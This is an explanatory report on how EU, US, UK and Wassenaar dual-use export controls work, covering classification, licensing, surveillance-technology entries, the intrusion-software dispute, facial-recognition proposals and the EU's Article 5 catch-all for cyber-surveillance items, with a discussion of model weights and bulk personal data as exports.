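# Extending export controls on dual-use surveillance technology to personal data and model weights

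## How do dual-use export controls work, and what do they apply to?

Dual-use export controls require companies, universities and private individuals to get a government licence before sending certain products abroad. These products have ordinary commercial uses, so governments do not ban them outright, but they also have military or repressive uses. Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the European Union's main law on the subject, covers items, "including software and technology", with both civil and military uses. Its definition, as reproduced by EU Monitor, expressly includes items that could help to make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) defines dual-use items more broadly, as those with civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement applications. The US definition easily covers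 equipment that lets a phone company inspect its traffic and also lets the police read it. The EU regulation deals with such equipment mainly through a special category, cyber-surveillance items.

Unlike sanctions, which cut off a particular country, company or person, export controls generally apply to a controlled item whatever its destination, with the closest licensing scrutiny reserved for the riskiest sales, according to Global Sanctions' *Export controls*.

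### From classification to licence

The exporter first classifies the product by comparing its technical characteristics with the entries on the control list, the official list of items that need a licence. Entries tend to be narrow. For example, the nuclear entry for graphite in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)616* (2021), an earlier text of the EU list, covers only graphite of very high purity (better than five parts per million "boron equivalent") and above a set density, in quantities of more than a kilogram. This entry matters to suppliers of reactor builders but not to pencil makers.

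If the product matches an entry, the exporter checks the destination. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each entry on its Commerce Control List gives one or more reasons for control, and a country chart shows which reasons require a licence for each destination. In the EU, every export of a listed item needs an authorisation, but a standing one often already covers friendly destinations. EUR-Lex's official summary of the regulation, *Dual use export controls*, lists Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that EU general export authorisations cover.

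If no general authorisation covers an export, the exporter applies to the national authority for a licence and states who will use the item, in which country and for what purpose. An individual licence covers one end-user, while a global licence covers several items, countries and users. Both last up to two years. Before approving or refusing the export, officials consider the state's international commitments, its foreign and security policy and the risk that the buyer will pass the item on. Exporters must keep their records for five years.

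EU member states rarely refuse dual-use export licences. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on the regulation puts authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, about 3% of EU goods exports to the rest of the world. About 85% of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications fell under EU or national general authorisations, where officials do not examine each sale in advance. Member states issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 denials, roughly one denial for every 38 licences. This ratio is a poor measure of what the controls prevent, because exporters who expect a refusal may never apply. Authorities do penalise some violations. Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144.

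Drafters of control lists cannot foresee every item that might be misused, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items depending on their intended use or user. Under the EU regulation, an unlisted item needs a licence if it is intended, even in part, for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, in military equipment for a country under an arms embargo, or as a component of illegally exported military items. Another catch-all covers cyber-surveillance items intended for use in repression. These requirements normally apply when the exporter knows of such a use or the authority notifies the exporter of it. In some member states, suspicion is enough, and a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists those states' rules, including those of Belgium's regions. In the United States, BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which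 tells it that a specific export now needs a licence.

Under a list, whether an export is controlled depends on what the product is, so the answer is the same for every seller of that product. Under a catch-all, it depends on the customer, so two identical shipments may need different treatment, and a seller who asks few questions may miss the requirement. Both methods, even the catch-all, apply only to items, meaning goods, software and technology.

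### Goods, software and technology

ECRA defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. The EAR define a commodity as any article, material or supply except software and technology. The EU list has no equivalent definition of goods, but in practice they are the equipment and materials, new or used, described in its entries.

Export controls define software more narrowly than everyday speech does. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which set out the EU list as of November 2025, defines it as one or more programs or microprograms "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", such as a disk or a memory chip. A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into such a form. The Wassenaar list, the international model for the EU's, and the EAR use nearly the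 same words. Because all these definitions center on instructions, they cover both source code, which programmers write, and object code, which machines run. It is less clear whether a file that contains no instructions counts as software.

The EU text defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods". This information may be technical data (blueprints, formulae, algorithms, tables, manuals) or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. For most of the list, the licence requirement covers only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or extending the controlled performance. If a laser is listed because of its power, for example, the process that yields that power is controlled, but the drawing of a standard casing is not. Required technology stays under control even when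 the recipient intends to use it for an unlisted item.

The definitions differ in one word that affects whether they cover software. Wassenaar refers to information for "a product", the EU to information for "goods", and the EAR to information for "an item", which includes software. Read literally, the EU definition would cover know-how for writing a program only if the program were itself a good. Individual entries close much of this gap by naming software explicitly. The definition in the military part of the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) also names software, referring to goods or software and counting source code as a form of technology.

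A new EU dual-use list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software firm AEB, describes mostly physical additions, such as chipmaking equipment and a ceramic powder, but also certain information-security libraries and know-how for designing turbine compressors.

### How to read a control code

Every entry has a five-character code. The Americans call it an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, and EU and UK codes follow the same pattern. The code 5A001 breaks down like this:

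| Part of the code | What it stands for | In 5A001 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | Category, from 0 to 9 | 5: telecommunications and "information security" |
| Letter | Product group, from A to E | A: systems, equipment and components |
| Second digit | Origin of the control (EU) or main reason for it (US) | 0: Wassenaar, or national security |
| Last two digits | Number within the group | 01: the first entry |

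The ten categories run from nuclear materials (0) through electronics (3) and computers (4) to aerospace and propulsion (9). The letters A, B and C cover goods, with B for test, inspection and production equipment and C for materials. D covers software and E covers technology. D and E entries usually relate to entries for goods. For example, 5D001 covers software for the equipment in 5A001, and 5E001 covers the technology for it. Anything after the first five characters, as in 5A001.f, marks a sub-entry, and some surveillance equipment is listed in sub-entries.

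In EU codes, a second digit of 1 generally indicates the missile-control regime and a 2 the nuclear suppliers' group. In November 2025 the EU began a "500" series for items that the international regimes had not agreed on, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. When the United States listed model weights in 2025, it used the code 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. It removed that entry in November 2026.

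### From Wassenaar to national law

The lists resemble one another because they draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that agree by consensus which conventional arms and dual-use items to control. It succeeded COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 states that kept sensitive goods from communist countries until 1994. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by a non-proliferation charity, describes a voluntary association with no treaty behind it and no formal way to enforce compliance. An item's place on the Wassenaar list therefore doesn't bind exporters until a government writes it into its own law.

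In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorizes export controls, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain the rules, including the Commerce Control List. That list includes Wassenaar items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls for national security reasons, according to its archived page *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

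The EU is not a member of Wassenaar. The only international export control regime it belongs to is the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, according to a second European Commission report, the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on the Commission's delegated powers. The member states make the commitments, and the Commission then replaces Annex I of the regulation, the EU's control list, which applies directly in every member state. The Wassenaar plenary that settled the 2025 changes met on 3 and 4 December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The Commission announced the matching EU update in September 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported, and it took effect in November,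 more than eleven months after the plenary.

Britain kept the EU's older regulation, No. 428/2009, as domestic law after Brexit and updates it alongside its own Export Control Order 2008. The 2021 EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland. The UK government marks each control-list entry that comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement with "[W]".

Governments may also control items that are not on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list, as the EU did with its 500 series and the United States did with its entry for model weights. One reason to do so is that changes to the list require consensus, so a single member can hold them up.

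China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and NTI mentions it only as a target of outreach in 2008. It has its own export control law and dual-use regulation, which its commerce ministry used in July 2026 to bar exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, in response to EU sanctions. The definition of dual-use items in Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) covers goods, technologies and services. If Wassenaar members agreed on an entry for personal data or model weights, it would place no duty on exporters in China.

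### What model weights and bulk personal data are

A trained AI model has two parts. The architecture describes the calculations and their order, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Training starts with more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. A separate program runs the finished model by turning the input, such as a sentence, into numbers, combining them with the weights layer by layer, and turning the result back into words.

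Model weights are numbers stored in files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A person reading the file would learn little from it, but anyone who has it, along with the model's architecture and enough computing power, can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge and can train it further for other purposes. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download these files, while developers of closed-weight models keep them on their own servers and sell access.

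Bulk personal data usually comes as a table with a row for each person or event. In a set of phone locations, a row might hold a device number, a latitude, a longitude and a time. A million phones logged 100 times a day produce 100 million rows a day, or about four gigabytes at 40 bytes a row. Other sets hold genomes, fingerprints, medical records or bank transactions. Data counts as "bulk" when it covers more than a certain number of people, a threshold above which the law treats the quantity itself as a security risk. For example, a year of location data shows which phones spend every night near a naval base and where their owners go on leave, while a single row shows only that a phone was near the base on a particular day.

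Unlike a machine tool, personal data and model weights can be copied, so the sender keeps the original and the recipient can make more copies. Once they have been sent, no later licensing decision can bring them back. They can also leave a country without passing through customs, but that alone does not exempt them from the law. EU law, as published on EUR-Lex, treats a person who transmits dual-use items electronically as an exporter.

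### Two kinds of harm

Surveillance tools came under export law because security services buy interception systems and use them on journalists or the opposition in their own countries. The purposes that NTI lists for Wassenaar concern regional security and the build-up of arms, and don't mention this kind of abuse. The EU has added it explicitly. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* on the regulation names human rights violations alongside weapons of mass destruction. The Commission reports that member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024 and refused 13.

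With bulk data and model weights, by contrast, the worry is usually about harm to people in the exporting country. A foreign intelligence service could use location records to find that country's soldiers, or medical and financial records to blackmail its officials. A hostile government could use a capable model to attack its computer networks. These concerns are closer to the original, military purpose of export controls than those behind the surveillance entries, even though data and weights look far less like anything on the control lists.

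Because of this difference, a licensing officer reviewing an interception system mainly has to find out how the buyer treats the people under its power, while one reviewing a dataset mainly has to find out who will end up with a copy. Even if a dataset's buyer has an excellent human rights record, the export is risky if the buyer's servers are easy to break into. Some exports raise both questions. For example, a foreign police force could use a face-recognition model to identify protesters at home, and a foreign spy agency could use a copy of it to identify the exporting country's diplomats.

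## Which surveillance technologies are on the control lists?

Governments have added five kinds of surveillance tool to the Wassenaar and EU dual-use lists since 2012, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. By the paper's count, 188 companies in 31 states make such tools, and just over half of the companies are in Europe.

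| Entry | Kind of tool | Wassenaar members agreed it in |
|---|---|---|
| 5A001.f | Equipment that intercepts mobile phone signals | 2012 |
| 5A001.j | Systems that search a country's internet traffic | 2013 |
| 4A005, 4D004, 4E001.c | Systems, software and know-how behind spyware | 2013 |
| 5D001.e | Software for police monitoring centres | 2019 |
| 5A004.b | Tools that copy the memory of locked devices | 2019 |

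This section uses the wording of the list the UK government published in December 2025, which takes these entries from Wassenaar. Later updates do not seem to have changed them. The Brussels Times named no surveillance tools among the additions to the November 2026 EU list, although the Commission also adjusted some definitions and control parameters. The official notice of the British changes due on 1 December 2026, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), names none either. Earlier, in December 2024, the new controls named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) covered sub-orbital spacecraft and metal powders.

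### Phones and internet traffic

Police can use a device called an IMSI catcher to find out who is at a demonstration. It imitates a mobile mast, nearby phones connect to it, and it records the number (the IMSI) that identifies each subscriber. Entry 5A001.f covers such equipment, together with equipment for "the extraction of voice or data, transmitted over the air interface", which means picking calls and messages out of the radio signal. The entry also covers jammers that exploit the workings of the mobile network, and radio monitoring equipment designed to detect any of these devices. A foreign supplier would therefore need an export authorisation to send a detector to a newspaper that suspects someone is running an IMSI catcher outside its office.

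The interception parts of the entry exclude equipment for Wi-Fi and analogue private radio, and equipment designed for mobile network operators. An ordinary mast handles the same subscriber identity numbers as an IMSI catcher, so without the exclusion for operators the entry would cover much of the normal telecoms trade.

Entry 5A001.j concerns interception on the scale of a whole country. It applies only if a system does all of the following:

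1. It analyses traffic at the "application layer", so that it recognises the e-mail, call or chat inside the data packets as well as their addresses.
2. It extracts selected metadata and content, such as messages, video and attachments.
3. It indexes what it has extracted.
4. It runs searches on "hard selectors", which are details tied to a person, such as a name, an e-mail address or a phone number.
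5. It maps the "relational network" of a person or group, in other words who is in touch with whom.

The system must perform the first three functions on a "carrier class" network, such as a national internet backbone, and be specially designed for the last two. The entry doesn't cover a system that lacks even one of the five. It therefore excludes a company's e-mail filter, which doesn't run on a carrier class network. It also excludes a state censorship filter that recognises and blocks forbidden pages but doesn't keep an index or map anyone's contacts, however much harm the filter does. A system that stores a nation's messages and lets analysts search them by phone number is excluded too if it can't map relationships.

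The drafters required equipment to meet every condition because network operators routinely inspect traffic to manage congestion and measure call quality, and the equipment they use can meet the first condition and part of the second. A note also excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for measuring service quality. But requiring every condition gives sellers an obvious way around the entry, which is to sell the search system first and the mapping module later. A companion entry, 5D001.c, makes this harder because it covers software specially designed to give equipment the functions listed in 5A001. It probably would not cover a general-purpose program for drawing networks of contacts.

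The history behind 5A001.j includes the French firm Amesys's sale of an internet-monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. A Paris court indicted four Amesys executives in 2021 for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). They deny the charges, and the cases are still open.

### Spyware and the systems that command it

Under the Wassenaar definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also take or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out outside instructions. Commercial spyware easily meets both conditions. Human Rights Watch says Gamma International's FinFisher can collect a phone's contacts, messages, photos and location and record its calls. In 2013 researchers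 found signs that governments including those of Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar had it. Gamma denied at the time that the products the researchers had identified were FinFisher.

Entry 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software, and 4D004 covers software for the same three jobs, but the list has no entry for intrusion software itself. For example, an intelligence officer might use a console to build a copy of the spyware suited to the target's phone (generation), get it onto the phone, perhaps through a link in a text message (delivery), and then switch on the microphone or fetch files (command and control). An exporter needs a licence for the console and the server behind it, but not for the copy that ends up on the phone.

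The control lists cover the system that runs spyware, but not the spyware itself. If the spyware were listed, a journalist who flew abroad with an infected phone would be exporting a controlled item, and so would an antivirus analyst who emailed a captured sample to a colleague in another country. A government customer has little use for a copy of the spyware without the system that runs it, so the drafters listed the system to control sales without also restricting victims and researchers.

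Most of the trouble that followed came from entry 4E001.c, which departs from this plan. It covers technology for the "development" of intrusion software and does not mention consoles or servers. The list therefore covers knowledge of how to write spyware, but not the spyware itself.

### Monitoring centres and locked phones

When a court orders a wiretap, the phone company delivers the results to the police through a standard connection called a handover interface. 5D001.e covers software that helps police make sense of this data. The software must be specially designed or modified for monitoring or analysis "for law enforcement purposes". It must use hard selectors, such as phone numbers, to search either the content of communications or metadata that a communications provider has supplied through a handover interface. It must also use the results to map a target's contacts or track the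 target's movements. For example, a detective might enter a suspect's phone number and get back a chart of everyone the suspect called last month, or a map of where the suspect went.

Entry 5D001.e excludes software for billing, service quality and mobile payments, along with the "mediation devices" that pass on intercepted material. Its condition on the source of metadata matters more. Police can also buy location records that brokers have gathered from phone apps, and a program that searches only those records can track a person just as closely. As worded, the entry does not cover that program, because the records are neither the content of a communication nor metadata from a phone company's handover interface.

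Entry 5A004.b covers items designed both to bypass a device's "authentication" or authorisation controls, such as a passcode, and to extract raw data, meaning the uninterpreted bits in its memory, without using the device's operating system. A typical example is the forensic laboratory equipment that police connect to a locked phone in their possession to copy its entire memory.

Some equipment that does similar work is not listed. The entry excludes tools limited to "logical" extraction, which copy the files that the phone's own system makes available. It also excludes "chip-off" tools, used after a technician has removed the memory chip from the circuit board, and tools that read memory through a test connection known as JTAG. Items made only for jailbreaking, which removes a manufacturer's restrictions from a device, are also excluded. Controls on know-how are looser here than for spyware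 because a note to 5E002 exempts technology for the listed forensic tools, so a company may need a licence to export a tool but not to explain to a foreign engineer how to build it.

### The quarrel over intrusion software, 2013–2021

The United Kingdom and France proposed the entries for spyware systems and internet surveillance, and Wassenaar members adopted them in December 2013. Human rights groups had campaigned for such controls after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when reporters traced surveillance equipment in the region to Western suppliers. The EU added the entries to its own list at the end of 2014.

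Security researchers, most of whom had not followed the negotiations, were alarmed when they read the text. They objected that the definition of intrusion software fits attack and defence equally well. To prove that a flaw in a program is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. An exploit can defeat a protection and make a program run instructions from outside, which is enough to meet the definition. A researcher in Boston might find a flaw in a German company's product and write to the company to explain how an attacker would use it. On a plain reading of 4E001.c, that message could be an export of technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences had similar concerns about 4D004, because their tools generate and deliver exploits.

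The United States had not yet adopted the entries when BIS proposed doing so in May 2015. Its notice in the Federal Register (2015) gave the 2013 wording, which was looser than today's and covered systems for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. BIS proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for items with "zero-day" capabilities, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, or with rootkits, which hide an intruder deep in a system. The rule would have seriously burdened multinational security firms even inside their own offices, since US law can treat showing technology to a foreign employee as an export. Licences also take weeks, while attackers may exploit a new flaw within days.

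BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal complications. This was an early sign that the rules could discourage people who look for flaws so they can be fixed.

At least one digital-rights group, Access Now, disagreed with the critics. In a 2015 review, it compared the two new controls with technical documentation of products then on the market and judged both controls to be narrowly tailored. That judgment is fair for the consoles and the backbone systems, but harder to defend for 4E001.c, whose text did not distinguish a spyware vendor's training course from a bug report.

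BIS never finalised the proposal. In 2016 the US government dropped it and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members agreed on three changes. "Command and control" replaced the vaguer "operation" and "communication with". A note to 4D004 excluded software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the receiving system, provided the result is not itself intrusion software or a 4D004 item. The members also exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entries.

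Both exemptions depend on who receives the information. UK government definitions limit vulnerability disclosure to reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Incident response means exchanging necessary information or software with those responsible for dealing with an attack. The researcher in Boston can now write to the German company without a licence. A researcher who sells the same flaw to a broker, or shares it with a friend abroad purely out of interest, cannot rely on the exemption. The definition of incident response mentions software, but the exemption applies only to the technology entries, 4E001.a and 4E001.c, so it does not cover a responder who needs to send a 4D004 tool.

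The United States adopted the entries in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar vote. The rule kept the entries broad but added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. ACE is not generally available for government customers in many countries of concern, or when the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission.

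Observers disagree about how much the entries have achieved. Bromley and Maletta credit export controls and sanctions together with "significant results", including a record of who sells what to whom and the ability to prosecute those who sell without permission. Human Rights Watch calls the 2013 listing an important first step but says it has limited ability to restrict sales because each government decides whether and how to enforce it. The list also has limited geographic reach. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, the spyware behind the scandals of 2021, is based in Israel. Israel runs its own licensing system but is not one of Wassenaar's 42 members.

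### What is missing: faces and other biometrics

None of the five categories covers facial recognition software, even if a city links it to street cameras and can follow a protester home. The categories all deal with communications or with access to a device, whereas facial recognition compares a picture from a camera with pictures in a database. Systems that identify people by their irises or the way they walk are not covered either. In the EU, a seller of such a system may still need a licence under the separate rules for unlisted items.

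The US list goes somewhat further than Wassenaar's. Entry 3A981, which BIS maintains on its own for "crime control" reasons, covers polygraphs, fingerprint analysers and automated systems for retrieving fingerprints. An American company may therefore need a licence to sell a police force a fingerprint database system, but the entry does not require one for a face database system.

BIS has also planned a wider control on network surveillance. Its spring 2025 agenda included a worldwide licence requirement for telecommunications network surveillance systems "meeting specified parameters", to match controls in partner countries (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). The target date was July 2025, but a later agenda moved the rule to the long-term list, which is for measures the department does not expect to act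 on within a year.

### The US proposal of July 2024

In July 2024, BIS proposed a rule to close the gap in controls on facial recognition. It had sought public comment on the idea four years earlier, and eleven of the 22 comments favoured controls based on the customer or the use over a new list entry. Exporters argued that the technology was already widespread, including in airports and in cars that unlock for their owners, and that any technical description would soon be out of date. Other commenters pointed to governments that use it to track individuals and link their movements to fingerprint, iris and DNA records. *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), the proposal published in the Federal Register, drew on both sets of comments.

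BIS proposed adding "facial recognition systems" to entry 3A981 on the control list and widening the corresponding software entry, 3D980. It argued mainly that software could now pick people out of a large number of images with little labour, a task that used to take thousands of hours of human work and was difficult or impossible on a large scale. Sellers would have needed a licence to export to most of the world, although exports to NATO allies, Switzerland, Japan and some other countries would have been exempt, according to the National Law Review.

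The draft wording was much rougher than that of 5A001.j. BIS explained that it meant systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but the entry omitted those words and had no technical criteria. Instead, the draft relied on exclusions for systems that merely detect a person or that check whether someone may open a phone, a car or a door. A phone compares one face with one stored face, while a police system compares one face with millions, but both may use the same software and differ only in the size of the database. The software entry also had a drafting fault, since it covered the matching of "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition", although facial recognition does not use voices or fingerprints.

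The other half of the proposal would have required exporters to obtain a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List to a "foreign-security end user" in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or in one that the US government treats as a sponsor of terrorism. BIS defined these end users as bodies with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and bodies that do such work for them, from prisons and labour camps to genomic data centres. Fire and ambulance services were exempt. This requirement did not depend on a definition of facial recognition, but it would have applied only to items on the list, so the proposed new entries were needed to cover face-recognition systems. BIS expected the whole rule to produce fewer than 200 licence applications.

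BIS (2024) extended the comment deadline from 27 September to 15 October 2024, and no final rule followed. In 2025 the Commerce Department listed a proposed rule to add and remove items controlled for crime-control reasons as withdrawn. That description matches the part of the plan that concerned the control list, but does not mention the part that concerned customers. A companion proposal on military and intelligence customers remained on the agenda. BIS can still act against individual buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. By July 2024 it had added 103 organisations to the list on human rights grounds.

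## How does the EU control surveillance products that are not listed?

An EU company that wants to sell face-recognition software to a foreign police force may need a licence even though the software is not on the control list. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is a catch-all control for "cyber-surveillance items" that a buyer may use for repression. The EU's earlier catch-alls covered only weapons and military uses, as SIPRI explained in an October 2024 analysis of the new control. Article 5 was the first to make human rights abuse a reason for controlling unlisted products across the whole EU.

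### What counts as a cyber-surveillance item

Under Article 2(20), a cyber-surveillance item is a dual-use item "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance of natural persons". It may monitor, extract, collect or analyse data, which must come from information and telecommunication systems. Both listed and unlisted products can meet this definition. The definition covers only dual-use items, so a dataset or a trained model would first have to count as goods, software or technology.

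The regulation does not explain these terms, but the Commission did in October 2024 in Recommendation 2024/2659, a set of guidelines for exporters. The same text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). The guidelines are not legally binding, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*, but the Commission discussed them with the member states before publishing them.

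A product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if this was the main purpose of its development, though it may have other uses. The definition excludes products for billing, marketing, measuring service quality, protecting networks or monitoring users' traffic, even though someone could use them to spy. The guidelines also give a more technical version of the test, which requires the product's features to be suitable for covert surveillance and to "objectively enable" it. The two versions can give different answers. For example, software that a firm wrote to follow shoppers around a department store may have exactly the features that a security service needs to follow a dissident, but the firm did not write it for secret surveillance.

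Surveillance is "covert" when people cannot reasonably expect it, and so have no chance to leave or change their behaviour. Surveillance with equipment in plain sight can qualify. Suppose a railway station has a sign saying that its cameras are for preventing theft, and the police run the footage through a face search to find out who travelled to a demonstration. This could count as covert under the guidelines, because the police are using the images for a purpose that the sign did not mention.

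SIPRI doubts that this works for face recognition. It finds it hard to see how a system that takes its images from publicly visible cameras could be specially designed for covert surveillance. The doubt is well founded, because whether surveillance is covert depends partly on what the buyer tells the public, while "specially designed" refers to what the developer set out to make. The same face-search program could be used openly in one city and secretly in another, and the exporter has to classify it before either city uses it.

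"Natural persons" are living human beings, so the definition does not cover software that watches a company, a building or a machine as such. The four verbs are alternatives, so a product needs only one of the functions. A tool that observes the flow of data packets monitors data, spyware extracts data from a phone, an IMSI catcher collects subscriber numbers, and a program that searches stored camera images for a face analyses data that someone else has gathered. In this respect the definition is much wider than entry 5A001.j on the control list, which requires a system to have five functions at once.

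The definition also requires that the data come from an information or telecommunication system. A street camera records the street itself, so the guidelines exclude it. Human Rights Watch counts video surveillance among the guidelines' examples of products that might need a licence, but the text under that heading gives the reason cameras do not. A camera network joined to artificial intelligence or big-data tools may, however, meet the definition as a whole system.

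Exporters and officials may still disagree about a particular product. According to the European Commission, it and the member states decide case by case, in the Surveillance Technology Expert Group, whether an unlisted product meets the definition. The national authority decides whether to grant a licence.

### How Article 5 works

A product that meets the definition needs a licence only if it is also intended for use in connection with internal repression, or with serious violations of human rights or of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in wartime. The guidelines follow the EU's rules on arms exports in counting torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention as internal repression. A violation may be "serious" because it is widespread or because it severely harms a few people. Findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council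 of Europe carry weight, but an exporter does not need to wait for one.

Under Article 5(1), an exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that a product is or may be intended, even in part, for such a use. The authority may have information that the exporter lacks, such as an intelligence report on the customer.

Article 5(2) sets a higher threshold for the exporter's own duty to notify. An exporter must notify the authority if it is "aware", according to its due diligence findings, that the product is intended for repression. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. Under the guidelines, awareness means positive knowledge, and a theoretical risk is not enough. The exporter clearly has to notify if a ministry's order specifies a tool for tracking opposition politicians. The answer is less clear if the exporter knows only that the ministry's police have jailed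 politicians in the past.

An exporter is not supposed to escape this duty by asking no questions. The guidelines require exporters to take steps to learn enough to judge the risk, and a leaflet from BAFA, the German licensing authority, warns that "passivity does not protect". Human Rights Watch quotes the leaflet but argues that the regulation does not compel exporters to search for risks and relies on them to report facts that could cost them a sale. The wording of Article 5(2) partly supports this criticism. The guidelines treat due diligence as a requirement of the article, but it mentions only the exporter's "findings" and does not specify what the exporter has to investigate.

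Article 5(3) lets member states go further and require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. According to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), ten states had done so by May 2026: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden and, in part, Belgium. Sixteen states have an equivalent rule for the older catch-alls on weapons and military uses. Six of these, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Austria and Finland, have no such rule for suspected repression.

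Human Rights Watch names France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain among Europe's largest exporters of cyber-surveillance items. Of these five, only Italy has adopted the suspicion rule. An Italian company that suspects its customer of planning to spy on journalists must apply for a licence. A German company with the same suspicion needs one only if it becomes aware of the plan or BAFA tells it that a licence is required.

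The remaining paragraphs of Article 5 are meant to stop a buyer from going to another member state after one has imposed a licence requirement. The state that imposed it must share the details with the other states and the Commission, unless it considers the transaction too sensitive. The other states have 30 working days to review the information and can ask for up to 30 more, but they do not have to impose the same requirement.

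Refusals have a stronger effect. Before an authority grants a licence, it must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning one with much the same product and the same customer. If so, it must consult that state. It can still approve the export, but must then explain its decision to the other states and the Commission.

If all 27 member states agree that such transactions need a licence, the Commission names the product in the Official Journal, along with the destinations where appropriate. Every exporter can then see the warning, but a single government can prevent publication by withholding its agreement.

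Once an exporter has to apply for a licence, the authority weighs the same considerations as for listed products, which are set out in Article 15. A recital in the regulation's introduction adds that authorities should consider the risk of repression in particular when they assess cyber-surveillance items. Human Rights Watch thinks this is too weak. The EU's common rules on arms exports require a refusal when there is a "clear risk" of internal repression, but the dual-use regulation lists those rules among several considerations for the authority to weigh, so it can recognise a risk and still grant the licence.

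### What the 2024 guidelines tell exporters

The guidelines ask an exporter to examine the product, then its potential for misuse, and then the people involved in the sale, including distributors and resellers. Some of the warning signs concern the product:

- The seller advertises it for covert surveillance.
- Someone has already used a similar product for repression.
- Someone has used it unlawfully against a member state or an EU citizen.

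Other signs concern the buyer. It may have obvious ties to a government with a record of repression, or belong to an armed force with such a record. It may also have resold surveillance tools to countries that misused them. An exporter that finds serious problems should stop the activity that contributes to the harm and inform the authorities.

The guidelines discuss several kinds of product without drawing up a complete list:

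| Product | Cyber-surveillance item? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras filming public places | No | They do not take data from an information or telecommunication system |
| Cameras combined with artificial intelligence or big-data tools | Possibly | The whole system may meet the definition |
| Face or emotion recognition used on stored video | Possibly | It must be specially designed for covert surveillance |
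| Location-tracking devices | No general answer | They have police, intelligence and commercial uses |
| Ordinary network-security equipment | No | It has a commercial purpose, but exporters should watch for misuse |
| Mobile phone jammers | No | They collect no data, although they are on the control list |

The guidelines first discuss ordinary uses of face recognition, such as confirming that a traveller matches a passport. Software that can monitor or analyse stored video comes closer to meeting the definition, but the exporter must still examine whether it is specially designed for covert surveillance. A company that sells one product to airports, shops and police forces can argue that covert surveillance was not the product's main purpose. That argument would be much harder to make for a version built for a secret police force to search years of street footage.

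The guidelines are less definite about location tracking. They describe how tracking has spread from specialised devices to smartphones and cars, using satellites, phone masts, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and they warn of its potential for mass surveillance. They also mention commercial uses, such as measuring how crowds move through shopping streets and sending people location-based advertisements. They do not explain which features would turn a commercial tracker into a cyber-surveillance item, so exporters have to work this out from the general definition.

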